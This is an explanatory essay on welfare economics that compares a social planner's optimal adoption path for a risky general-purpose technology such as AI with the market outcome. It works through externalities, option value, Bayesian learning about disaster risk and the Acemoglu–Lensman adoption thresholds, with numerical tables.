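# Social planner and market equilibrium in the adoption of a risky general-purpose technology

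## The question and the economics it rests on

A general-purpose technology is one that firms in almost every industry can use and that keeps improving long after its invention. Electricity and the computer are standard examples, and many economists now include artificial intelligence. Such a technology can raise output across the economy, but it may also carry dangers that nobody understands well when firms first adopt it. How fast should an economy adopt such a technology, and how fast will it do so if each firm decides for itself?

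Suppose a hospital, a bank and a social media company can each buy the same new technology. The hospital would use it to read scans, the bank to assess loans, and the social media company to write and rank posts. All three expect to produce more with it, but they also know that it may turn out years later to have very harmful uses, and that by then they may be unable to return to their old methods. If that happens, the hospital will face injured patients and lawsuits, while the social media company may have filled public debate with falsehoods while its revenue rose. Each weighs its own gains and losses. Someone who counted the effects on everybody might tell the hospital to adopt the technology and the social media company to wait.

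The social planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses adoption in every sector to maximize expected social welfare. A sector is a line of business, such as banking, and models often treat it as if a single firm ran it. The equilibrium is the adoption pattern that results when each firm chooses what is best for itself, given what the others do. Economists use the planner as a benchmark, which doesn't imply that they favor central planning. The main formal comparison of the planner's choice and the equilibrium is in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), which models an economy that can move, sector by sector, from a safe old technology to a risky new one that improves faster.

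### When the market reaches the planner's answer

The first welfare theorem, economic theory's best-known result on whether private choices go right, gives conditions under which a market equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. The conditions are that firms and consumers take prices as given and have the information they need, that a market exists for everything people value, and that nobody's choices affect anybody else except through prices. In the words of an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, "All gains from trade" are then "exhausted". The intuition is that a price reflects what it costs other people to supply a good, so a buyer who looks only at the price already takes those costs into account.

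Efficiency is a narrow standard because an efficient economy can still be very unequal. Acemoglu and Lensman set distribution aside by assuming one representative household, which receives all the output and suffers all the damage. With only one household, the efficient outcome is the same as the planner's choice.

An externality, an effect of one party's activity on others that no price captures, breaks this agreement. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) uses the traditional example of pollution. The polluter counts its own costs and ignores those of people nearby, so it produces more than it would if it had to bear both. The same reasoning applies to the three adopters. The figures below are invented expected values over the whole future, all in the same units.

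| Adopter | Gain from adopting now | Expected harm to everyone | Part of that harm the adopter bears | Planner's choice | Adopter's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 6 | 5 | Adopt | Adopt |
| Bank | 10 | 14 | 11 | Wait | Wait |
| Social media company | 10 | 30 | 2 | Wait | Adopt |

All three adopters ignore some of the harm they cause, but only the social media company makes the wrong choice. Its gain of 10 is more than the harm it would bear but less than the harm it would cause, and an externality changes a decision only in that range. Acemoglu and Lensman raise a similar concern about real platforms, which could profit from carrying pervasive disinformation even though it could be disastrous for democracy.

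Externalities can also benefit others. Helbling's example is research, which adds to knowledge that other firms use without paying for it. If the hospital works out how to use the new technology well and other hospitals copy its methods, it captures only part of the benefit, and adoption may be too slow. Such spillovers are central to the theory of general-purpose technologies that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed. Knowing that an externality exists is therefore not enough to tell whether firms will adopt a technology too fast or too slowly.

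The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that private bargains can remove the inefficiency without a tax or regulation. In this case, the people at risk would pay the social media company to wait. As Helbling explains, such bargains require clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and no uncertainty or unequal information between the parties. A disaster from a general-purpose technology seems unlikely to meet any of these conditions. The people at risk may be the whole population, nobody holds a legal title to an honest public debate, and nobody knows how large the harm would be.

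### Discounting, hazard rates and beliefs

Discounting converts decades of gains and losses into the single figures in the table. At a discount rate ρ, a benefit of 1 that arrives t years from now counts as e^(−ρt) today. Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4 percent a year, so 100 units of output count as 67 if they arrive in ten years and about 14 if they arrive in fifty. A flow of 1 unit a year that never ends has a present value of 1/ρ, or 25. If the flow grows at rate g, its present value is 1/(ρ − g), so growth of 2 percent a year doubles the value to 50. This formula holds only if ρ is larger than g. Otherwise the sum is infinite and the planner cannot use it to compare paths, which is why Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the discount rate exceeds the new technology's growth rate.

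The hazard rate, λ, describes the timing of a disaster. It is the instantaneous chance per year that the disaster strikes, given that it is coming and has not yet struck. A hazard rate of 0.05, the value in Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, gives a chance of just under 5 percent within any one year and an average wait of 20 years. About half of such disasters would strike within 14 years, and more than a third would still not have struck after 20.

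Neither the planner nor the firms know whether the technology is of the dangerous kind, so they hold a belief, μ, the current probability that it is. They update this probability by Bayes' rule as time passes without a disaster. Suppose 1,000 economies each start with a belief of 20 percent, and the technology is dangerous in 200 of them and safe in 800. With a hazard rate of 0.05, disaster strikes about 126 of the 200 within 20 years. In the remaining 74 dangerous economies and the 800 safe ones, planners and firms have seen no disaster and cannot tell which group they are in. Their belief should now be about 74 out of 874, or 8.4 percent. After 40 years without a disaster, it would be 3.3 percent.

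In continuous time the rule is

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

With a hazard rate of 0.05, the belief falls by 0.8 percentage points a year when it is 20 percent, and by only about 0.4 points a year once it reaches 8.4 percent. The risk that society faces at each moment is the belief times the hazard rate, μλ, which falls from 1 percent a year at the start to about 0.4 percent after 20 quiet years.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

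If years without a disaster suggest that a technology is safe, a decision-maker has a reason to wait. That reason is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. Economists worked this out for land and forests in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in important cases, justify restricting the activity that causes them. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring highway around Paris that threatened public forests.

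The basic model has two periods and a tract of wild land. In each period the owner can develop the land or preserve it, and development is permanent. The later benefits are unknown today but will be known when the second period begins. Analysts used to replace the unknown benefits with their expected value and calculate from that. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that he did this too.

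*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives an example in which the usual rule, to invest whenever the expected net value is positive, leads to the wrong choice. An irreversible project costs 1 and will return either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Its expected return is 2, so investing today has an expected net value of 1 and passes the test. If the owner instead waits a year and learns the return, they can invest and gain 3 if it is 4, or drop the project and lose nothing if it is zero. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 1.5, or 1.44 after a year's discounting at 4 percent, which is more than the value of investing today.

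The gain from waiting comes entirely from the information. An owner who waited a year and learned nothing would face the same gamble a year later, with a value of 0.96, which is worse than acting today. Learning is therefore worth 1.44 minus 0.96, or 0.48. In Traeger's example, waiting is better than acting today as long as a unit of value in the second period is worth more than two thirds of a unit today. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, the owner should wait up to about ten years for the information, and act at once if learning would take longer.

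For the general case, write B(0,θ) for the second-period benefit of keeping the land wild and B(1,θ) for the benefit of developing it, where θ stands for whatever is unknown today. Then

E[max{B(0,θ), B(1,θ)}] ≥ max{E[B(0,θ)], E[B(1,θ)]},

where E is the expected value. The left side is the average result of choosing after θ is known, and the right side is the result of choosing beforehand. The difference is the option value, or quasi-option value, of not developing today. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning, and it vanishes if any one of them is missing. As Fisher stresses, it does not depend on risk aversion. Even a risk-neutral owner, who values a sure 10 the same as an even chance of 20 or nothing, should wait in Traeger's example. (Finance has a related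 measure, also called option value, which nets off the value of acting today. In the example it comes to 0.44. Fisher took the two measures to be equivalent; Traeger shows that they differ, although they lead to the same decision.)

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the size of option value in a partly hypothetical case. They considered a remote Mexican tract where a wild relative of corn grows, which might one day allow breeders to produce a perennial crop. They put the expected future benefits of developing the tract at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at only $0.8 billion. The option value still came to $0.33 billion, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that much. Option value therefore raises the threshold for taking an irreversible step, in this case by a moderate amount, but does not rule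 it out.

In a laboratory experiment framed around portfolios and investments, Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later will take a less irreversible position today. The original proofs cover only all-or-nothing choices or benefits that rise linearly with the amount of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends the result to a wider class of problems but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. These limits matter little for Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because each sector makes an all-or-nothing choice and welfare is linear in output.

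A more serious doubt concerns where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann assume that learning does not depend on development, and they flag this assumption as "very important". In their example, botanists can study the wild corn without ploughing up the hillside. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information. Waiting then yields no information, and the option value calculated above disappears. Much of the argument for slow adoption depends on which case a new technology resembles, and that is an open question.

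Keeping the old technology corresponds to preserving the land, and adopting the new one corresponds to development, except that adoption is only sometimes permanent. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest secondary schools as an example of permanent adoption. Once language models are in general use there, it may be impossible to withdraw them, even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

### Where the question came from

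Economists long studied the parts of this problem separately. Environmental economists studied irreversible damage and the value of waiting, but usually for a single project, such as developing a valley or building a road. Economists who studied technology adoption asked why firms and countries take up new methods early or late, and paid little attention to whether society might discover that a method was harmful. Work on rare disasters, which Thomas Rietz began in 1988 and Robert Barro and Martin Weitzman later developed, covered the effect of a small chance of catastrophe on asset prices and cost-benefit analysis, but mostly left out technology adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman brought these strands together in a July 2023 working paper, a few months after a public letter had called for a pause in the development of powerful AI. They remarked that there was little economic analysis of whether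 slowing a promising technology "would ever make sense". Their main result is that the planner adopts gradually. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in September 2024.

### What the planner knows and can do

The planner in such a model does not know whether the disaster will come, and shares the firms' belief about how likely it is. But the planner knows a great deal else, including the hazard rate, the growth rates of both technologies, the chance that each sector will be locked in, and the harm each sector would do after a disaster. Firms are just as well informed about their own sectors. This deliberate simplification is useful because any gap between the two adoption patterns must then come from firms' incentives, not from ignorance. The planner also has complete control over adoption. A decision to keep the new technology out of banking until a certain year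 takes effect at once, with no interference from lobbying, evasion or a change of government.

No real government comes close to having the planner's knowledge or power. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the few parameters that determine the best path. They think it reasonable to assume that regulators have some knowledge of which uses are the most dangerous, and point to the European Union's AI Act, which, as proposed, put stricter rules on "high risk" uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. But a regulator can sort uses into broad classes without knowing the damage in each sector. Governments also have limited power, especially over what happens outside their borders. Helbling observes that global policies on greenhouse gases are extremely hard to agree on and enforce when some firms and individuals stand to lose, and a technology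 whose harms cross borders would present the same difficulty. A regulator who aims at the planner's path with only partial knowledge and control can also make mistakes that the planner never would, such as holding back the hospital while the social media company goes ahead.

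## What a planner would do: gradual adoption, safest sectors first

At every moment, the planner must decide which sectors should use the new technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner decides by checking one inequality for each sector, and a reader can calculate the whole path of adoption from these inequalities.

### Sectors, output and damage

Each sector has a label i between 0 and 1, and there is a sector for every number in that range. Economists call such a collection a continuum. No single sector is large enough to affect the total, and adoption is the fraction of the range that has switched. A sector that keeps the old technology produces Q_O a year. One that uses the new technology produces α_i Q_N, where α_i measures how well the technology suits that line of business. The qualities Q_O and Q_N grow at rates g_O and g_N, with g_N the larger of the two. If x_i is 1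 in sectors that use the new technology and 0 in the rest, total output is

Y = ∫ [(1 − x_i)Q_O + x_i α_i Q_N] di,

where the integral runs over all sectors from 0 to 1. Output simply adds up, so what banking gains from the new technology does not depend on whether hospitals use it. That is a strong simplification for a general-purpose technology, since real industries buy from one another, but it lets the planner treat each sector separately.

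After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology causes damage of δ_i Q_N a year, measured in units of output. Total damage is

D = Q_N ∫ δ_i x_i di.

Damage grows with the technology's quality because it comes from misuse of the same capabilities that make the technology productive. A system that writes better prose also writes better disinformation. A sector that returns to the old technology stops doing harm, but some sectors cannot return. With probability η_i, sector i must keep using the new technology forever if it is using it when the disaster strikes. The draws are independent across sectors, so if η_i is 0.5 for every sector, half of the adopting sectors end up stuck. The disaster is a single event for the whole economy, although Acemoglu and Lensman note that their results would be the same if each sector faced its own disaster and beliefs about it followed the same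 rule.

The updating rule for the planner's belief, dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ), has a simple solution in terms of odds. The odds that the technology is dangerous, μ/(1 − μ), shrink at the constant rate λ. An initial belief of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, so with a hazard rate of 0.05 the belief after t quiet years satisfies

1/μ = 1 + 4e^(0.05t).

This formula does not depend on adoption. The disaster is as likely to strike, and society learns as quickly, when no sector uses the new technology as when every sector does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning from real-world use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, likewise class the model as one of learning by waiting. Years without bad news can also reassure people in models where they learn only through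 use. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, study firms that try out equipment with an unknown failure rate, such as the lithium-ion batteries that Airbus dropped from a new jet after suspected battery fires on Boeing's Dreamliners. In their model, a firm learns nothing from equipment it doesn't use. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption that learning doesn't depend on adoption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses of a technology before its use is widespread.

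### The planner's value equations

Let V be the expected present value of all future output, net of damage, while no disaster has happened, and let W be the corresponding value after a disaster. V depends on the belief μ and on the two qualities. W depends on which sectors are stuck, but not on μ, because after a disaster everyone knows that the technology is dangerous.

Consider a short interval of length dt before any disaster. The economy produces Y dt. With probability μλ dt the disaster strikes during the interval, and the future is then worth W. Otherwise it is worth V plus whatever V has gained in the meantime. Discounting at rate ρ and dropping the terms in dt squared, which are negligible, gives

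ρV = max { Y + μλ[E(W | x) − V] } + dV/dt.

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard tool for decisions that unfold over time, and it resembles the pricing of an asset. If V were the price of a share in the economy's future, ρV would be the return an investor requires each year. That return is the sum of a dividend, Y; an expected capital loss from the disaster, μλ[E(W | x) − V]; and the ordinary change in price, dV/dt, as the technologies improve and the belief falls. "Max" means that the planner picks the pattern of adoption x that maximizes the expression in braces. E(W | x) is an expected value because the planner cannot know in advance which adopting sectors would be stuck.

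After the disaster the equation is

ρW = max { Y − D } + dW/dt.

Once the disaster has happened, the planner subtracts damage from output and drops the hazard term. The planner must keep the new technology in sectors that cannot switch back to the old one, but can choose freely in all the others.

A free sector would keep the new technology after a disaster only if its output net of damage, (α_i − δ_i)Q_N, exceeded Q_O. Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their main case that δ_i is at least as large as α_i, so the new technology does at least as much damage as it produces. Every free sector then returns to the old technology for good, and its future output has a present value of Q_O/(ρ − g_O). The present value for a stuck sector is (α_i − δ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N), which is zero at best and usually negative.

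### The adoption rule

Suppose the planner considers moving one sector to the new technology today. Output changes at once by α_i Q_N − Q_O. The move also changes what the sector would be worth after a disaster. Under the old technology it would certainly be worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O). Under the new one it would be worth that amount with probability 1 − η_i, and the stuck sector's value with probability η_i. Nothing else in the equation for V depends on the choice, since neither the growth of the technologies nor the speed of learning does. The planner should therefore adopt when

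α_i Q_N − Q_O > μλη_i [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ_i − α_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is today's gain. The term in square brackets is the loss from being stuck, which consists of everything the old technology would have produced and the net damage the sector causes forever. The planner multiplies that loss by μλη_i, the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves this sector unable to go back.

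Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with the following numbers. They base the growth rates on past growth and a consultancy's forecast for AI and other automation, and they set the prior belief at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Discount rate | 4% a year |
| g_O | Growth rate of the old technology | 2% a year |
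| g_N | Growth rate of the new technology | 2.6% a year |
| λ | Hazard rate, if a disaster is coming | 0.05 a year |
| η | Probability that an adopting sector is stuck | 0.5 |
| α | Suitability of the new technology, the same in every sector | 1 |
| δ | Social damages | Spread evenly from 1 to 5 |
| μ(0) | Initial belief that a disaster is coming | 20% |
| q(0) | Initial quality gap, log(Q_N/Q_O) | 0 |

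The hospital, the bank and the social media company from the earlier example fit this range almost exactly if their damages keep the same proportions, since 6, 14 and 30 scale to 1, 2.33 and 5. After 20 years without a disaster, the new technology is 12.7 percent better than the old, and the belief has fallen to 8.4 percent. The chance that a disaster strikes within the year and leaves a given adopter stuck is about 0.21 percent. The comparison below assumes that the old technology produces 100 a year in each sector at that date.

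| Sector | Damages δ | Gain per year | Loss if stuck | Expected loss per year | Planner's choice in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 12.7 | 5,000 | 10.5 | Adopt |
| Bank | 2.33 | 12.7 | 15,700 | 33.1 | Wait |
| Social media company | 5 | 12.7 | 37,200 | 78.4 | Wait |

All three sectors gain the same amount, so they differ only in their damages. Even the hospital has a lot to lose, because damage equal to its output would leave it producing no net value, while the old technology would have produced 100 a year, growing forever.

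The rule depends only on the planner's current belief, so a planner who expected to learn a great deal over the next decade would make the same choice today as one who expected to learn nothing. In the land development examples, the prospect of information was the whole reason to wait. Here, however, the planner can withdraw the new technology from any sector at no cost at any time before a disaster. Adoption becomes irreversible only if the technology is in use when the disaster arrives. The arrival is the information, and a sector that still uses the old technology is sure to be able to respond to it. The right-hand side of the rule is therefore an option value, expressed as a cost per year.

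Acemoglu and Lensman write that gradual adoption is optimal because it "enables greater learning". In their equations, however, the planner's choices don't affect the speed of learning. Gradual adoption limits how much of the economy is exposed while the belief that the technology is dangerous is still high.

### The damage threshold

If α and η are the same in every sector, only δ_i differs, and the rule becomes a cutoff. Divide both sides by Q_N, write e^(−q) for Q_O/Q_N, and solve for the value of δ at which the planner is indifferent. That value is the damage threshold L:

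(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O).

The planner adopts the new technology in exactly those sectors whose damages are below the threshold L. This threshold rises as the technology's lead over the old one grows and as the believed probability of a disaster falls. As long as no disaster strikes, both happen continuously, so L keeps rising and sectors switch one after another, from the lowest damages to the highest. Each sector switches only once, and even the most harmful one eventually does.

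In year 30, for example, the quality gap is 30 × 0.006 = 0.18, so e^(−q) is 0.835 and the gain, as a share of Q_N, is 0.165. The belief is 5.28 percent, which makes μλη equal to 0.00132. Dividing the gain by μλη gives about 124.7, and subtracting 0.835 × 50 = 41.8 leaves 82.9. Multiplying by ρ − g_N, which is 0.014, gives 1.16, and adding α gives a threshold of 2.16. Damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5, so the share of sectors below the threshold is 1.16 / 4, or 29 percent. The same steps give the rest of the path.

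| Years without disaster | Quality advantage of the new technology | Belief | Damage threshold L | Share of sectors using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 0.30 | 0% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 13.2% | 0.59 | 0% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 8.4% | 1.13 | 3% |
| 25 | 16.2% | 6.7% | 1.56 | 14% |
| 30 | 19.7% | 5.3% | 2.16 | 29% |
| 35 | 23.4% | 4.2% | 2.98 | 50% |
| 40 | 27.1% | 3.3% | 4.10 | 78% |
| 43 | 29.4% | 2.8% | 4.96 | 99% |

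The threshold passes 1, the lowest damages in the economy, shortly after year 18, and it passes 5 shortly after year 43. The hospital adopts in year 18, the bank in year 31 and the social media company in year 43. (Acemoglu and Lensman also try a growth rate of 3.8 percent for the new technology, and full adoption then takes almost 60 years.)

Slow adoption limits the damage from a disaster. Suppose the disaster strikes in year 30, when the whole economy would produce 100 with the old technology. On the planner's path, 29 percent of sectors have adopted the new technology by then, and total output just before the disaster is about 106. Half of the adopters are stuck, but they are among the least harmful sectors, and output net of damage falls to about 75. If every sector had adopted, output before the disaster would have been 120. Half the economy would then be stuck, including half of the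 most harmful sectors, and annual damage would exceed output by about 70.

The long wait also means that most disasters would do no damage. Of every 100 economies in which a disaster is coming, about 60 would experience it before year 18, while no sector uses the technology. The most questionable part of the calculation is the assumption that dangerous uses would become apparent at the expected rate in an economy that has not adopted the technology. The planner's belief that a disaster is coming falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent only because none has occurred by then. If the danger is hard to see until people use the technology, the planner learns much less from those 18 years.

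### Why the planner waits 18 years to begin

Much of the 18-year wait results from the assumption that q(0) is zero, rather than from extreme caution about a danger that probably doesn't exist. In year 0 the new technology is just as good as the old one, so adopting it brings no gain and any risk is enough to rule it out. The gain then grows by only about 0.6 percent of output a year.

For the least harmful sectors, with damages equal to 1, the adoption rule simplifies to

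Q_N/Q_O − 1 > μλη/(ρ − g_O) = 1.25μ.

At the initial belief of 20 percent, the new technology must therefore be 25 percent better than the old one before any sector should use it. In year 18, the belief has fallen to 9.2 percent and the required advantage to 11.5 percent, which equals the actual advantage, so the planner begins adopting the technology.

Waiting 18 years also forgoes little output. Even if there were no danger, adopting everywhere in year 0 instead of year 18 would add output with a present value of only about 0.8 of the first year's output, while the old technology's whole future is worth 50 times that year's output. The planner gives up little because the new technology is barely better than the old one during those years. A technology that firms already pay to adopt presumably offers them more than this, so the first 18 years of the calculation are a poor guide to such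 a technology.

The next table applies the same formula with one number changed at a time.

| Case | First sectors adopt | Half of sectors | All sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| New technology starts 25% better | At once | Year 24 | Year 34 |
| Initial belief 10% instead of 20% | Year 12 | Year 25 | Year 32 |
| Half the chance of being stuck (η = 0.25) | Year 12 | Year 26 | Year 34 |
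| Double the hazard rate (λ = 0.1) | Year 17 | Year 27 | Year 32 |

The head start removes the initial wait but brings full adoption forward by only nine years. The planner delays adoption in the most harmful sectors mainly because the belief must first fall to about 3 or 4 percent.

A higher hazard rate has two opposing effects. At any given belief that the technology is dangerous, it makes the planner more cautious, because a disaster is more likely to strike this year. But it also makes each year without a disaster more informative. If a disaster would typically happen within 10 years, 20 years without one are strong evidence of safety, and this belief falls so fast that the planner finishes adoption 11 years sooner. In this model, dangers that would take a long time to cause a disaster therefore delay adoption longest.

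Learning accounts for most of the adoption in the later part of the path. If the belief never moved from 20 percent, the planner would not begin until year 37, and the threshold would never rise above 3.8, however good the new technology became. Thirty percent of sectors would keep the old technology permanently. In those sectors, improvements in the new technology would never outweigh the constant risk, because the damage it could cause grows in step with its output.

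### Why adoption usually speeds up

In the baseline, adoption rises by 11 percentage points between years 20 and 25 and by 28 points between years 35 and 40. It accelerates even though learning slows down. The belief falls by about 7 points in the first 10 years and by only 2 points between years 30 and 40.

This happens because the belief is in the denominator of the threshold formula. Adoption therefore depends on the proportion by which the belief falls, and halving a small belief raises the threshold more than halving a large one. With the quality gap held at its year-30 level, a belief of 10.6 percent gives a threshold of 1.29, and 7 percent of sectors should adopt. Halving the belief to 5.3 percent raises the threshold to 2.16 and adoption to 29 percent. Halving it again, to 2.6 percent, raises the threshold to 3.91 and adoption to 73 percent. Each halving takes roughly 14 or 15 years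 but raises the threshold about twice as much as the one before. The planner weighs expected damage, which is the belief times the damage, so a belief half as large justifies adoption in a sector about twice as harmful.

Acceleration is not inevitable even here, because the widening quality gap works against it. Each further improvement in the new technology raises the relative gain by less than the last, so going from 10 to 20 percent better matters more than going from 110 to 120. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, once the new technology is the more productive one, the threshold accelerates if and only if g_N − g_O is below a limit G, which rises without bound over time. Their 2023 working paper printed this inequality the wrong way round. The formula for G in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) gives a limit of 6.4 percentage points a year at the start of the baseline. The actual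 difference is 0.6 points, and it could not exceed 2 because g_N must stay below the discount rate. The threshold therefore accelerates from the beginning with these parameters.

The share of sectors that adopt accelerates along with the threshold only because the model assumes, for convenience, that damages are spread evenly across sectors. If most sectors had damages just above 1 and a few had very large ones, the same threshold would lead most of the economy to adopt soon after year 18, but the rest would take decades to follow. If damages clustered around 3, adoption would follow an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends. Nobody has measured how damages are distributed across sectors.

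### When learning slows adoption down

A different kind of variation between sectors reverses the result. Suppose that all sectors would cause the same damage but that the new technology suits some of them better than others. The planner then adopts first where the technology is most productive, and the cutoff is a minimum productivity, A, instead of a maximum damage. Acemoglu and Lensman solve this case when both technologies grow at the same rate g, which isolates the effect of learning. The cutoff is

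A = e^(−q) + δ · μλη/(μλη + ρ − g).

When the belief is small, the second part of this expression is nearly proportional to μ, whereas the damage threshold depended on 1/μ. The cutoff therefore falls toward zero along with the belief, quickly in the early years and more slowly later.

In an example with the baseline values of ρ, λ and η, both technologies grow at 2 percent a year, q is 0, δ is 3, and α is spread evenly from 1 to 2. The planner starts with a cutoff of 1.60, so 40 percent of sectors adopt immediately. After 20 years without a disaster, the cutoff is 1.29 and 71 percent of sectors have adopted. Adoption reaches 88 percent after 40 such years and 95 percent after 60. It slows over time, from a gain of 31 percentage points in the first 20 years to 7 in the last 20.

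Both results follow from the same adoption rule. When sectors differ in damages, the planner leaves the most dangerous ones until last and accepts them only once the belief is very low. At that point, small further reductions in the belief lead the planner to add many sectors. When sectors differ in productivity, the last ones to adopt are those that gain little from the technology. Even a small remaining risk keeps them out, so the planner adds only a few of them as the belief falls through its last small reductions.

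Acemoglu and Lensman prove the slowing result only for equal growth rates and for beliefs below a threshold that is always less than one half. They describe it as a tendency of learning, and a widening quality gap could change the shape of the adoption curve. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into the accelerating curve, because real sectors differ in both respects at once. In the appendix, they find that when α, δ and η all vary, gradual adoption remains optimal and enough variation in damages pushes adoption toward acceleration. A planner who knew only that the technology was risky and improving could conclude that adoption should be gradual, but not that it should start slowly and finish fast.

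### What "safest" means

The general case also changes the order of adoption. Each sector then has its own damage threshold, which depends on its productivity and its chance of being stuck with the technology after a disaster, so the sector that would do the least damage need not go first. In this model, the planner weights the harm a sector would do by its chance of being stuck. In year 20 of the baseline, the social media company's chance is 50 percent, and its expected loss of 78.4 a year far exceeds its gain of 12.7. If its chance of being stuck were only 8 percent, its expected loss would fall to about 12.5, slightly less than its gain, and it could adopt long before the bank, whose damages are less than half as large.

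Being able to withdraw a technology is therefore at least as valuable as reducing its harm. If a sector had no chance of getting stuck with the new technology, the planner would let it adopt as soon as the technology was better than the old one, however large its damages. This assumes that a sector that isn't stuck switches back the instant disaster strikes, before doing any harm. The assumption would fail for a technology whose misuse went unnoticed for years or whose first misuse did permanent damage.

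Sectors with mild damages may also have to wait. The main case assumes that the damage in every sector would be at least as large as its output, but Acemoglu and Lensman also solve the model without that restriction. If a sector's damage would be half its output, with the other values as in the baseline, the new technology would still yield something of value there after a disaster. But it would yield less than the old technology until it became twice as good, which takes about 116 years from the start. A sector stuck with the new technology would be worse off until then. To avoid that temporary loss, the planner holds this sector back for about eight and a half years. A sector that could do no damage at all adopts as soon as the new technology is better.

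## Does faster progress call for slower adoption?

If a new technology improves faster, its lead over the old one widens sooner, and one might expect the planner to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the opposite can be true. When a disaster would do large damage, faster improvement should slow adoption down. They call this their most surprising conclusion, and it needs five assumptions:

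1. Damage grows in proportion to the new technology's quality, so whatever improves the technology also makes a disaster worse.
2. In the marginal sector, the one the planner is about to add, damage after a disaster would exceed output.
3. Some adopters cannot go back, and those that are stuck stay stuck forever.
4. Welfare is linear in output, so a unit of damage counts as much in a rich economy as in a poor one, and the discount rate ρ is larger than g_N.
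5. The speed of learning does not depend on g_N.

### How growth enters the threshold

The formula for the damage threshold can be rearranged as

L − α = (ρ − g_N) × [ (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O) ].

A higher growth rate g_N directly shrinks the first factor. It also enlarges the bracket, because the quality gap q widens by g_N − g_O each year.

The first factor reflects the harm from being stuck. A stuck sector's net damage grows at g_N forever, so damage that starts at one unit today has a present value of 1/(ρ − g_N). With a discount rate of 4 percent, that is 71 units if the technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and 500 units if it grows at 3.8 percent, the higher of the two rates that Acemoglu and Lensman try. In year 30, the faster growth makes the bracket about 3.5 times as large, because the technology is by then much better than the old one, but it also cuts the first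 factor to a seventh. The threshold therefore falls from 2.16 to 1.57, and the share of sectors that should use the technology falls from 29 to 14 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the result: damage grows faster, and a short delay matters less when most of the technology's value lies in the future. Both work through the term ρ − g_N. As g_N approaches ρ, this term goes to zero while the bracket stays finite, so the threshold at any given date falls to α and adoption falls to zero. The future is then almost infinitely valuable, so the planner gives up a few decades of gains to protect it.

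The two growth rates give the following paths if no disaster occurs.

| Year | Share of sectors, growth of 2.6% | Share of sectors, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Adoption of the faster technology starts near year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower one, because adoption in the least harmful sectors requires only a sufficient quality advantage, which the faster technology reaches sooner. The slower technology overtakes it in adoption shortly before year 22 and is fully adopted near year 43, while the faster one is not fully adopted until about year 59.

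### The result holds only near the discount rate

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that there is always a date after which slightly faster growth means less adoption, and that this date comes sooner the higher the growth rate already is. Before that date, the widening quality gap can dominate, so faster growth can increase adoption. Under the condition in their online appendix, the date comes after about 10 years at 3.8 percent growth and 35 years at 3 percent. At 2.6 percent it comes after about 250 years, two centuries after the planner has finished adopting, so a small increase in growth from that rate speeds up adoption along the whole path. The table below applies the threshold formula to a wider range of growth rates.

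| Growth rate of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Share in year 30 | Share in year 40 | All sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | Year 31 | 0% | 22% | Year 55 |
| 2.6% | Year 18 | 29% | 78% | Year 43 |
| 3.0% | Year 13 | 40% | 92% | Year 41 |
| 3.4% | Year 11 | 34% | 74% | Year 44 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | 14% | 30% | Year 59 |
| 3.9% | Year 9 | 8% | 16% | Year 70 |

The planner reaches full adoption soonest when the technology's growth rate is about 3 percent. Full adoption takes longer than in the 2.6 percent case only if growth exceeds about 3.3 percent, and at 3.99 percent it would take 113 years. With these parameters, faster progress calls for slower adoption only if the technology's growth rate is already close to the discount rate.

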